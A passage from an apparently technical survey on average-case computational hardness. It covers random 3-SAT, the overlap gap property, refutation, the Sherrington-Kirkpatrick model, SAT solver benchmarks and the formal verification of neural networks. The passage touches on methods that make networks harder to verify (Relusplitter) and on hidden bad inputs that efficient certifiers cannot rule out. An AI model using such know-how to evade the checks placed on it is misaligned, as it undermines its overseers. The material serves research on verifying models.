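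For 3-SAT, a short calculation shows that solutions must disappear once the ratio is high enough. Any fixed assignment of true and false violates a random clause with probability 1/8. There are $2^n$ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

$$2^n\left(\tfrac78\right)^m.$$

The expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows if $m/n$ is above $\ln 2/\ln(8/7)$, about 5.19. The chance that a formula has any solution is at most that expected number, so almost every formula above this ratio has none.

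The change happens at a lower ratio, just above 4.26 clauses per variable according to calculations from statistical physics that *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) describes as very precise. For large $n$, almost every formula below this threshold has a solution and almost every formula above it has none, although mathematicians have proved the threshold's location only for large $k$. The expected number of solutions is misleading between 4.26 and 5.19 because rare formulas have enormous numbers of them. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, for example, the expected number is about $10^{40}$, yet almost every such formula has no solution.

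### Where the solutions lie

For large $k$, the same calculation gives a bound of about $2^k\ln 2$ clauses per variable, and the true threshold is very close to it. The known efficient algorithms stop finding solutions at a much lower ratio, about $(2^k/k)\ln k$. For $k=20$, these ratios are about 727,000 and 157,000. Between them, almost every formula has solutions, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The gap may not exist for small $k$, where Gamarnik thinks it entirely possible that survey propagation, a method that passes estimates back and forth between clauses and variables, solves random formulas.

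Physicists looked for the cause in how the solutions are arranged. For large $k$, near the ratio where the algorithms stop finding solutions, almost all the solutions separate into clusters. Within a cluster, any solution can be reached from any other by changing a few variables at a time. Reaching a different cluster requires changing a number of variables proportional to $n$, and the assignments along the way violate a number of clauses proportional to $n$.

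Clusters alone do not prove that a problem is hard, and *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) calls them only a hypothetical explanation. The clusters contain all but a tiny fraction of the solutions, but an algorithm does not choose among solutions uniformly, so it may find one of the rest. Gamarnik's example is the symmetric binary perceptron, where the task is to choose $n$ signs so that many random weighted sums of them all stay within a fixed range. Almost every solution is far from all the others, yet message-passing methods appear to find solutions when there are few constraints.

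The overlap gap property is a stricter condition that allows no exceptions. A problem has it if every two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. One of Gamarnik's examples is number partitioning, the task of dividing $N$ items with random, normally distributed weights into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. The smallest achievable difference is about $\sqrt N\,2^{-N}$.

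Consider all the divisions that bring the difference down to $\sqrt N\,2^{-0.9N}$. Each of the $2^N$ divisions does so with probability of about $2^{-0.9N}$, so about $2^{0.1N}$ of them succeed. Now take pairs of divisions that disagree about a fraction $x$ of the items. There are about $2^{N(1+h(x))}$ such pairs, where $h(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$, and both members of a pair succeed with probability of about $2^{-1.8N}$. The expected number of successful pairs is therefore about

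$$2^{N(h(x)-0.8)},$$

which is tiny whenever $x$ is between zero and about 0.24. With 1,000 items, there are about $2^{100}$ good divisions, and any two of them disagree about at least 240 items or so.

Such a gap defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the instance changes slightly. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a stable algorithm always finds near-optimal solutions. Run it on a random instance, then redraw the instance's entries one at a time, running the algorithm again after each change.
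2. Once every entry is new, the instance is independent of the original. Near-optimal solutions of independent instances are almost always far apart, so the final output is far from the first one.
3. Each change moved the output only a little. At some point, the output must have been at an intermediate distance from where it started.
4. If the gap holds across the whole sequence of instances, no near-optimal solution exists at that distance. The algorithm must have failed somewhere along the way.

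Many algorithms are stable in this sense. Gamarnik's list includes approximate message passing, a quantum method called QAOA, and local algorithms, which set each variable using only its neighbourhood. It also includes low-degree polynomials, even of degree up to order $n/\log n$, for random $k$-SAT and several related problems. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) covers shallow circuits and Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise.

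Comparing two solutions at a time often gives a barrier that is too weak. In Karp's clique problem, the gap between pairs appears only for cliques larger than about $1.71\log_2 n$, while greedy search reaches $\log_2 n$. For independent sets in sparse graphs, a closely related problem, comparing several solutions at once lowers the barrier to the level that simple algorithms reach. Brice Huang and Mark Sellke extended the comparison to trees of solutions that branch at every scale. According to the workshop report *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, by Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues, Huang and Sellke identified the best value an efficient algorithm should reach as the highest value at which such trees exist. They proved for several models that a broad class of stable algorithms cannot exceed this value.

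### An easy problem with a gap

The overlap gap property does not rule out every efficient algorithm. In a random XOR formula, each condition is an equation that gives the parity of a few variables, as in learning parity with noise but without the noise. Suppose that there are 10,000 variables and 9,000 equations, each containing ten random variables. If two assignments are both solutions, then every equation must contain an even number of the variables on which they differ, since otherwise its parity would change. The expected number of sets of $d$ variables with this property is about

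$$\binom{10{,}000}{d}\left[\frac{1+(1-2d/10{,}000)^{10}}{2}\right]^{9{,}000}.$$

The sum of this over every $d$ from 10 to 3,100 is less than one in 100,000. If the formula has any solutions, it has at least $2^{1000}$, and almost certainly any two of them differ in either fewer than 10 variables or more than 3,100.

Gaussian elimination nevertheless solves the equations quickly. The argument about stable algorithms does not apply to it, because changing the right-hand side of one equation can change thousands of variables in its answer. A gap is therefore good evidence that methods that improve a solution by small adjustments will fail, but much weaker evidence that methods that use a problem's algebra will fail. As of 2021, Gamarnik knew of no problem that appeared hard but lacked the gap. However, he was considering search, and certification can be hard even without a gap.

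### Proving that a formula has no solution

Certifying that a logical formula has no solution is called refutation, and it corresponds to proving that a network has no bad input. A refutation algorithm answers either "unsatisfiable" or "don't know", as Tzameret describes in *Sparser Random 3-SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013).

A refutation proves that a particular formula has no solution, wherever the formula came from. The expected number of solutions is weaker evidence, because it is an average over the formulas that a random procedure can generate. For a random formula with 10,000 variables and 60,000 clauses, this average is about $10^{-469}$, so the formula almost certainly has no solution. But the average doesn't apply to a formula of unknown origin, and even a formula that really was random could be a rare exception.

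With enough clauses, refutation is easy. One simple method sets a single variable $x_1$ to false and then to true, and refutes the formula if both settings lead to a contradiction. Setting $x_1$ to false leaves two literals in every clause that contained $x_1$ without a negation, and setting it to true does the same to every clause that contained its negation. A two-literal clause "$a$ or $b$" means "if not $a$, then $b$", so a program can quickly find any contradiction by following chains of such implications. Random two-literal clauses contradict one another once they outnumber the variables. Each setting leaves about $3m/2n$ of them, so the method needs around $2n^2/3$ clauses, or 67 million when $n$ is 10,000.

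Better methods combine information from the whole formula, and the best efficient ones that Tzameret cites need on the order of $n^{1.5}$ clauses for $n$ variables. With 10,000 variables, that is 1,000,000 clauses, ignoring constants, while solutions disappear at about 43,000 clauses. Between these two counts, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, but no known efficient algorithm can prove it for a typical one.

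The difference between search and refutation is even clearer when the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, consider formulas whose ratio of clauses to variables grows without limit. A random assignment satisfies about 7/8 of the clauses, and no assignment does noticeably better, so choosing one at random gives a near-optimal solution. Yet lower bounds for the sum-of-squares method suggest that no efficient algorithm can certify that even one clause must fail, unless the number of clauses is well above $n^{1.5}$.

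An older result concerns resolution, a proof system with a single rule. One may conclude "$A$ or $B$" from "$A$ or $x$" and "$B$ or not $x$", where $A$ and $B$ are groups of literals. Repeating this until no literals remain proves that the formula is contradictory. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for almost every random 3-SAT formula with a fixed ratio above the first-moment bound, every resolution refutation has a length exponential in $n$. Refutations are this long because the contradiction emerges only from a large part of the formula. Any small group of clauses is easy to satisfy, because its clauses share few variables.

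The theorem shows that no short resolution proof exists, so no search method, however clever, can find one. This matters in practice because when the standard satisfiability programs report that a formula has no solution, they have in effect built a resolution refutation. However, resolution also needs exponentially long proofs for random XOR formulas with too many equations to have a solution, and Gaussian elimination refutes these quickly. The bound therefore rules out only fast methods based on resolution.

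In 2002, Uriel Feige hypothesized that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most random 3-SAT formulas without ever refuting a satisfiable one, however large the constant ratio of clauses to variables. The hypothesis is unproven, but Feige showed that if it is true, several other problems are hard even to approximate in the worst case, such as dividing a graph into equal halves with few edges between them.

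The note on finding backdoors, discussed earlier, shows how to turn a formula into a network that gives a bad output for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied. If the formula is random and well above the threshold, almost certainly no input produces a bad output, but under Feige's hypothesis, no efficient program can certify this for most such networks. These networks are still contrived, because somebody has to design the weights that encode the random clauses.

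### Proofs that exist but that nobody can find

Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed in 2006 that random 3-SAT formulas can have short refutations that nobody knows how to find. For formulas with about $n^{1.4}$ clauses, they described a kind of witness that almost always exists and that a computer can check quickly. With 10,000 variables, that is about 400,000 clauses instead of 1,000,000.

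The witness works by turning clauses into parity equations. Suppose that a formula did have a satisfying assignment, and let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the fractions of clauses in which it makes one, two or three literals true. These fractions add up to 1, and two other facts restrict them:

- In a random formula with many clauses, each variable appears about as often negated as not. About half of all the literals are therefore true under any assignment, so $p_1+2p_2+3p_3\approx\tfrac32$.
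- A calculation with eigenvalues can certify that no assignment gives much more than three-quarters of the clauses a mixture of true and false literals. A satisfying assignment must therefore have $p_1+p_2\lesssim\tfrac34$, and so $p_3\gtrsim\tfrac14$.

Subtracting the sum of the fractions from the first relation gives $p_2+2p_3\approx\tfrac12$. Since $p_3$ is at least about 1/4, $p_2$ must be close to zero. Nearly every clause would then contain an odd number of true literals, so the assignment would satisfy nearly every clause as a parity equation.

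The rest of the witness shows that no assignment can do this. It consists of many small groups of clauses that contradict one another when read as equations. For example, four clauses might contain the variables

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3),\quad (x_1,x_4,x_5),\quad (x_2,x_4,x_6),\quad (x_3,x_5,x_6).$$

Each variable appears twice, so all the variables cancel when the four equations are added. If the clauses contain an odd number of negations, the sum is $1=0$, so any assignment must violate at least one of the four equations. If there are enough such groups with little overlap, no assignment can satisfy nearly every equation, so the formula has no solution.

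Checking the witness only requires adding equations and computing eigenvalues, but finding the contradictory groups is difficult. According to Tzameret, the best known algorithm at this density takes time $2^{O(n^{0.2}\log n)}$. For 10,000 variables, the exponent is about 84, ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms. That is far below the exponent of 10,000 for trying every assignment, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

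Witnesses may also exist at much lower densities. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) used a non-rigorous calculation from physics to predict that they exist above 19 clauses per variable, or 190,000 clauses for 10,000 variables, though they would probably be very difficult to construct. A trained network could likewise have a short, checkable proof of good behaviour that no efficient procedure can find.

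### The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

In random 3-SAT with few clauses, both search and refutation may be hard. A model from the physics of magnets separates the two much more cleanly. Imagine $n$ people in which every pair has a random degree of liking or dislike for each other, and divide the people into two camps so that friends are together and enemies apart as far as possible. Bandeira and colleagues write this as

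$$\max_{x}\;x^{\top}Wx,\qquad x_i=\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $W$ is a symmetric table of independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/n$ off the diagonal. The sign of $x_i$ shows which camp person $i$ joins. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced the model in 1975.

For any vector of length 1, the expression is at most the largest eigenvalue of $W$, which is close to 2 for large $n$. Computing this eigenvalue therefore proves that no division into camps scores above about 2. The true maximum is close to 1.526, according to a formula by the physicist Giorgio Parisi. A simple search method takes the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, keeps only the signs of its entries, and scores about 1.273.

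Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, gave an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to 1.526. It gives each person a number, initially near zero, and adjusts the numbers in many small steps. Each step multiplies $W$ by a vector built from the previous steps, corrects for reusing the same matrix, and adjusts each number with functions taken from Parisi's theory. By the end, nearly all the numbers are close to $+1$ or $-1$, and rounding them gives the camps. To get within a factor $1-\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the algorithm takes $C(\varepsilon)\,n^2$ operations, where $C(\varepsilon)$ depends only on $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the same problem is NP-hard, and hard even to approximate well.

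Montanari had to assume that the model has no overlap gap. Physicists had long believed this, but the proofs are recent. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved the assumption in the form Montanari used, which concerns typical overlaps between configurations at low temperatures. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extended the result to zero temperature, where only near-optimal solutions count. It follows that for any value from 0 to 1, some pair of near-optimal solutions has an overlap close to it. Chen states that ChatGPT 5.6 wrote the zero-temperature proof and that he then read and verified it. He also states that a computer check of the main theorems takes seven analytic facts as given.

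The latest algorithm, from *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026), reduces the work to order $n^2/\varepsilon$ for large enough $n$, not counting the computation of Parisi's functions. The paper also assumes the zero-temperature condition and does not rely on the new proofs of it.

Bandeira and colleagues gave evidence that certification is much harder in this model. They argued that no efficient algorithm can certify any bound below 2 for typical matrices, even though the true maximum is about 1.526. Their argument modifies a random matrix to hide a much better solution:

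1. A random matrix has many eigenvalues close to 2, and their eigenvectors span a random subspace.
2. Rotate the eigenvectors so that this subspace nearly contains a random vector whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt n$, and leave the eigenvalues unchanged.
3. The modified matrix now has a solution that scores close to 2. Any valid certifier must therefore refuse to give it a bound clearly below 2.
4. If an efficient certifier gave such a bound for typical random matrices, it would tell them apart from the modified ones.

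Bandeira and colleagues then showed that low-degree polynomials cannot make this distinction. Adding a good solution directly to the matrix would not have worked, because it would have enlarged the top eigenvalue and made the solution detectable. In the second step, the hidden vector has to lie nearly, but not exactly, in the subspace, because the lattice method of Zadik and colleagues could find one that lay exactly in it. The conclusion is conditional, and the recent counterexamples to the low-degree conjectures weaken it somewhat, but nobody has found a certificate that beats the eigenvalue.

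This result also explains why convex relaxation, a popular approach to optimisation, does poorly here. A convex relaxation replaces the allowed solutions with a larger set over which a computer can find the exact maximum. That maximum is an upper bound for the original problem, so every relaxation is also a certifier. If certification below 2 is hard, no efficient relaxation can have a maximum close to 1.526. Montanari's algorithm avoids this difficulty because it only has to find a good solution, not prove that no better one exists.

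Parisi's formula gives the maximum for almost every random matrix $W$, so someone who has drawn $W$ at random can be almost sure that the algorithm's answer is near-optimal. If the matrix comes from elsewhere, they can still check the answer's score but apparently cannot efficiently rule out a hidden solution that scores much higher. Trained networks have no equivalent of Parisi's formula. Testing many networks from the same training procedure can show how often bad behaviour appears on the tested inputs, but a certificate for one network would have to cover every input, including those that testing would almost never reach.

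## How solvers fare on random, industrial and network-derived instances

Verifiers are programs that try to certify that a neural network behaves well on every input in a given region. They work much like SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Researchers have timed SAT solvers on random and industrial formulas for decades, and the results differ greatly between the two.

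Many SAT solvers build on DPLL, a backtracking search from 1962:

1. If a clause has only one literal left, make that literal true.
2. If a variable appears only negated or only unnegated, give it the value that satisfies its clauses.
3. Otherwise, pick a variable, try one value and simplify the formula.
4. If a clause has no literals left, go back and try the other value.

DPLL is complete, meaning that with enough time it always ends with either a solution or a proof that none exists.

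### The peak near the threshold

Random formulas at first had a reputation for being easy. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, trace this reputation to work from 1979, which implied that DPLL is fast on average if each literal enters each clause with a fixed probability. Franco and Paull showed in 1983 that this speed was due to the distribution, because a fixed number of random guesses almost always solves such formulas. Many later experiments also used easy formulas, including some with thousands of variables that solvers finished after backtracking at most two or three times.

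Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed how to generate hard random formulas by giving every clause the same number of literals and varying the ratio of clauses to variables. Cook and Mitchell reproduce the results for 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables, where difficulty is the median number of times DPLL calls itself. DPLL solved most formulas very quickly below three clauses per variable and needed moderately more work above six. Between these ratios, the work peaked sharply, close to the ratio at which half the formulas have a solution.

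Far below this ratio, a formula has so many solutions that most sequences of choices lead to one. Far above it, contradictions appear after a few choices, so DPLL abandons each branch early. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, and a branch can go deep before it fails. Another group found the same pattern in 1992 with a substantially different algorithm. DPLL takes extremely long on some rare formulas at low ratios, which the median doesn't reflect, but improved backtracking methods seem able to solve them.

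A modern computer can solve any formula with 50 variables, so the growth of the running time matters more than the height of the peak. Crawford and Auton measured this growth in 1996 with a highly refined version of DPLL. The work grew roughly as $2^{n/19.5}$ near the threshold and as $2^{n/68}$ at higher ratios. Adding 100 variables therefore multiplied the work by about 35 in the first case and by less than 3 in the second. The growth is still exponential at higher ratios, as Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem on resolution implies. In 1997, Cook and Mitchell considered DPLL and its variants hopeless on many threshold formulas with much more than 400 variables.

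Finding solutions turned out to be much easier than proving that there are none. WalkSAT, which Selman, Kautz and Cohen introduced in 1994, starts from a random assignment. It then repeatedly picks a violated clause and changes one of its variables, chosen either at random or to satisfy the most clauses overall. On formulas with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses, WalkSAT succeeded about half the time and took about an hour per formula. Only about half of such formulas are thought to have solutions, so it probably solved most of those that do. But a failed run doesn't show whether the formula has no solution or WalkSAT missed one.

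Survey propagation is incomplete in the same way. Jia, Moore and Strain (2007) point out that testing such methods requires hard formulas known to have solutions. Near the threshold, complete solvers are too slow to find these among large random formulas.

### Industrial formulas

Engineers also use SAT solvers, for example to plan deliveries or check that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003, *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*) report that solvers could by then handle formulas from such problems with up to a million variables and five million clauses. A million variables is 2,500 times the 400 at which random formulas became difficult for DPLL.

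Part of the improvement came from conflict-driven clause learning. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination elsewhere in the search.

But better solvers can be only part of the explanation. Clause learning is a form of resolution, so Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem still rules out quick refutations of large random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. The industrial formulas that these solvers refute quickly must therefore differ from them, and researchers have proposed several accounts of how.

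### Backdoor sets and communities

Williams and colleagues proposed that practical formulas contain a small set of variables that control the rest, which they called a backdoor. The term is unrelated to the hidden triggers in neural networks. A set of variables is a backdoor for a given fast simplification procedure if some choice of values for them lets the procedure find a solution. It is a strong backdoor if every choice of values lets the procedure either find a solution or prove that none remains. A formula with a strong backdoor of 12 variables needs at most $2^{12}=4{,}096$ runs of the procedure, however many other variables it has.

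Researchers measured backdoors by modifying a solver to record how few variables it had to fix before simplification alone could complete a solution. The smallest backdoor they found in a logistics planning formula with 6,783 variables and 437,431 clauses had 12 variables. Across five practical formulas, the backdoors had between 12 and 53 variables, or roughly 0.2% to 1.1% of each formula's variables. Random 3-SAT formulas do not seem to have such small backdoors.

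These measurements cover only formulas with solutions. They help explain successful search, but proving that a formula has no solution needs a strong backdoor, which Williams and colleagues had not yet measured. A small backdoor may also be of little use to a solver that isn't given its variables. The logistics formula has about $10^{37}$ possible sets of 12 variables, so the solver needs a rule that is good at choosing the right ones. Even a known backdoor can take a lot of computation to use, since 53 variables have about $9\times10^{15}$ possible settings. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows, under a weak complexity assumption, that a backdoor can be easy to find while the right values for its variables are hard to find.

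A second explanation is community structure. A formula can be drawn as a graph that links every two variables sharing a clause. The formula has community structure if its variables fall into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Ansótegui, Giráldez-Cru and Levy studied this property of SAT formulas in 2012. If the groups are nearly independent, a solver can deal with much of each one separately and combine the results.

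However, community structure does not by itself make a formula easy. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) shows that random formulas with this structure can still require exponentially long resolution proofs. For example, a formula might consist of 100 groups of 1,000 variables, with no clause connecting one group to another. If 99 groups are easy to solve and the last is an unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formula just above the threshold, the whole formula has clear community structure, but a solver can refute it only by refuting the random group. At Crawford and Auton's growth rate, that group's 1,000 variables multiply the work by about $3\times10^{15}$.

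*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li and colleagues, 2021) describes communities that divide repeatedly into smaller ones. This finer description would distinguish the example from a formula that divides at every level, because the example's random group has no clear subdivisions.

Some other kinds of order make formulas harder. In 1996, Bayardo and Schrag generated random 3-SAT formulas in which every literal appears equally often. Near their own threshold, at about 3.6 clauses per variable, these formulas were significantly harder for DPLL than ordinary random ones. Formulas that describe an engineered device can also be hard. Cook and Mitchell suggested encoding a circuit that multiplies two numbers, fixing its output to the product of two random primes, and asking a solver for the inputs. A solver that found the inputs quickly would factor the product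 quickly. They believed that SAT solvers were far behind ordinary methods at factoring, despite the circuit's regular structure.

### Running times on neural networks

Many verifiers work on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier first computes a range for each neuron's input over all the network inputs under consideration. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the verifier may have to consider two cases, one for each side of zero, much as DPLL tries both values of a variable. With $k$ unstable neurons, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of cases. Tighter bounds let the verifier discard many combinations at once. NeuralSAT, one such verifier, also uses clause learning.

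*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of test problems for complete verifiers and other tools. One well-known set uses networks with 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. When their creators first verified them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tests let only a single pixel change. Running time therefore depends on the input region as well as the size of the network. Architecture matters too, and the vision transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers because larger ones are so difficult to verify.

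The clearest measurements come from networks that Kaulen trained to make robustness easier to prove. For each of 10,000 test images per network, the verifier that won the 2026 competition had 1,000 seconds to determine whether any allowed change to the pixels could cause a misclassification. The table gives the share of images on which it timed out.

| Image collection and largest pixel change | Narrower network | Wider network |
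|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of the brightness range | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network increased the number of undecided cases in two of the three settings. In the first setting, the verifier proved that the narrower network was correct and robust on 66.0% of the images, compared with 60.3% for the wider one. If all the undecided cases were safe, the figures would be 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the verifier cannot show which network is more robust.

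Fewer cases went undecided for the CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand larger changes, but these networks were also much less accurate. They classified about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 84% for the networks trained for smaller changes. Making a network easier to verify may reduce its accuracy, although part of the difference could come from the harder task.

Verification time also depends on how the weights implement a function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. For example, for any number $a$,

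$$z = a + \max(z-a,0) - \max(a-z,0).$$

If $z$ is always positive, one stable neuron can represent it. But if $z$ can be above or below $a$, the right-hand side replaces that neuron with two unstable ones. The network behaves as before, but the verifier has more cases to check. Here someone deliberately made the network harder to verify. Gradient descent is not designed to do this, but ordinary training does not reward stable neurons either.

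Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the note on finding backdoors does. It contains 50 formulas with solutions and 50 without, each with at most 100 variables and five clauses per variable. The formulas are small because the benchmark tests whether verifiers give correct answers.

None of these measurements shows whether training makes a network easier or harder to verify than random weights would. Testing this would require networks with the same architecture and properties but different weights. The competition's CORA benchmark comes close. It trains one architecture on three image collections, using an ordinary method and two methods meant to ease verification, but it has no version with random weights. Another benchmark uses randomly generated networks, but their special lattice structure permits fast verification algorithms, so they cannot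 stand in for ordinary random weights.

Most of the competition's problems also concern small regions around particular examples. Ladner and colleagues describe one benchmark in which verifiers must cover the entire range of possible inputs, but its networks have only two to six input variables.

Industrial formulas show that structure can make an otherwise hard problem manageable. Most of their structure comes from people who divide circuits and plans into parts with limited connections, and nobody divides a trained network's weights this way. The network might still have something like a strong backdoor, such as a small set of neurons whose states determine the rest of the calculation. But the success of SAT solvers on engineered formulas is no reason to assume that gradient descent produces one.

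## Networks with random weights: what is hard and what is easy

An untrained network, with random weights, is the closest neural counterpart of a random graph or formula. It appears to be hard to learn such a network's behaviour from examples and to certify some of its properties, but it can be easy to find a bad input and to estimate the network's average behaviour.

### Learning a random network from examples

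Much of the theory concerns learning. A learner sees only a list of inputs and the labels an unknown network gave them, and must predict the labels of new inputs by any method. Theorists already knew that this is hard in the worst case, even for networks with a single hidden layer. But the weights of real networks look partly random, so some property common to random weights might have made learning easy.

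Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, showed that no such property exists for several natural ways of drawing the weights, provided that refuting certain random formulas is hard. Their networks compute

$$h_W(x)=\min\Big\{1,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x)\Big\},$$

where the weights in each $w_i$ are random, for example independent Gaussian numbers, and the number of hidden neurons $m$ is only about $\log^2 n$ for $n$ inputs. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 3/4, its mean squared error is at most 1/10. Daniely and Vardi proved that no efficient learner succeeds for every distribution of inputs. If a property shared by 90% of random networks made learning easy, a learner could exploit it and succeed on most random networks, which the theorem rules out.

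Their assumption is related to Feige's hypothesis about random 3-SAT, but it allows many more clauses and also longer ones. The assumption is that for every power $n^d$, there is some clause length $K$ for which no efficient algorithm can tell random $K$-SAT formulas with $n$ variables and $n^d$ clauses from satisfiable ones.

The weights are random in this theorem, but an adversary who knows them chooses the distribution of inputs. Daniely and Vardi prove a similar result for convolutional networks, which apply one row of weights to successive blocks of the input, and in this case it is easy to see how much the adversary's freedom matters. Suppose that a row of weights $w_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$, encodes a hard problem. Multiply each weight by a random number $r_i$ that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and divide the matching input by the same number:

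$$(r_iw_i)\cdot\frac{x_i}{r_i}=w_ix_i.$$

The network's output is unchanged, and the new weights have exactly the distribution of the $r_i$. The hard network now looks like a random one, but only because the inputs compensate for the random weights, which natural inputs would not do.

When inputs are Gaussian, an efficient algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer if their weights are not degenerate (roughly, if no neuron's weights are close to a linear combination of the others'). Adding a little random noise to any weights almost always removes degeneracy. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) asked whether such noise also makes deeper networks learnable. An adversary picks the weights, independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, and the learner sees examples with Gaussian inputs. They proved that, if local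 pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm can learn networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output in this setting.

A local pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that looks random. It starts from $n$ secret random bits and a public list of random groups, each containing a constant number $k$ of positions. It computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to the secret bits in one group. The assumption is that, for any power $s>1$, some $k$ and some rule produce $n^s$ output bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses with an advantage above 1/3. This is a planted random problem much like learning parity with noise. If the rule were a plain parity, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret, so a leading candidate combines a parity with a majority vote.

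Neither theorem covers a network with entirely random weights and Gaussian inputs. Daniely and Vardi let an adversary choose the inputs, and Daniely and colleagues let an adversary choose the network before noise is added.

A more serious limitation for inspection is that the learner never sees the weights. Someone who has them can solve the learning problem by running the network to predict every label. Daniely and colleagues also cite a result by Chen and others that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning deeper networks remains hard even when the learner can submit any input and see its label. Someone studying a model through a public interface is in a similar position. An inspector with the weights must instead find out what a known function does on inputs that nobody has tried.

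### Verification after random changes to the weights

The earlier proofs that verifying a network with known weights is NP-hard use weights set by hand. These proofs may seem to depend on exact coincidences, such as a contribution that peaks at exactly 1 for two particular input values. If they do, a little noise in the weights might make verification easy. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is very slow on a few contrived problems but fast on average once small random noise is added to their numbers.

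Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a result that rules this out for verification. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers a verifier that must always give the correct answer. An adversary picks a network, and Gaussian noise then shifts every weight and bias. Unless all NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, no such verifier has a polynomial average running time for every network the adversary could pick. The proof has four steps:

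1. Take 3-SAT formulas with $m$ clauses that either have a satisfying assignment or have no assignment that satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, by a theorem of Johan Håstad.
2. Turn the formula into a network with four hidden neurons per clause and inputs between 0 and 1. Its highest output is exactly one-third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. The peak is therefore $m/3$ for a satisfiable formula and at most $3m/10$ otherwise.
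3. Call the network safe if its output never exceeds $19m/60$, which is halfway between the two values. The peak is then at least $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, away from the threshold.
4. Add noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to each of the roughly $14m$ weights and biases. On average, this moves the output by no more than about $0.009m$ at any input. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

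The four neurons for a clause work as follows. Let $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ be the values of its literals, each between 0 and 1. The clause contributes

$$\frac23\sum_{j=1}^3\max\!\big(0,\ell_j-\tfrac12\big)-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\frac13\Big).$$

With one true literal this is $1/3-0$, with two it is $2/3-1/3$, and with three it is $1-2/3$, so every satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot make the total any higher.

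The gap between 90% and 100% is essential because a single violated clause lowers the peak by only 1/3, however long the formula is, and the combined noise of thousands of weights could hide that drop. When a tenth of the clauses fail, the drop grows as fast as the noise.

Soltanalian's theorem shows that networks that are hard to verify need not depend on exact coincidences in their weights. Most of the original weights in the contrived network are between 1/3 and 1 in size, so adding noise of 0.0005 barely changes them. The theorem does not apply to networks whose weights are entirely noise, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

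Wurm also studies uncertain weights, but he lets an adversary choose each weight from a small range instead of adding noise once, and asks whether any choice can make the network misbehave. Even for networks whose neurons simply pass on their weighted sums, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is again a worst-case result, whereas the undetectable backdoors mentioned earlier rely on random problems believed to be hard on average.

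### Two weight settings with the same labels

In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) look for average-case hardness in a perceptron, a network with a single layer. The perceptron has $N$ weights, each $+1$ or $-1$, and labels a data point by applying an activation function to the weighted sum of the point's entries. A collision is a pair of different weight settings that produce identical lists of labels for the same $P$ random data points.

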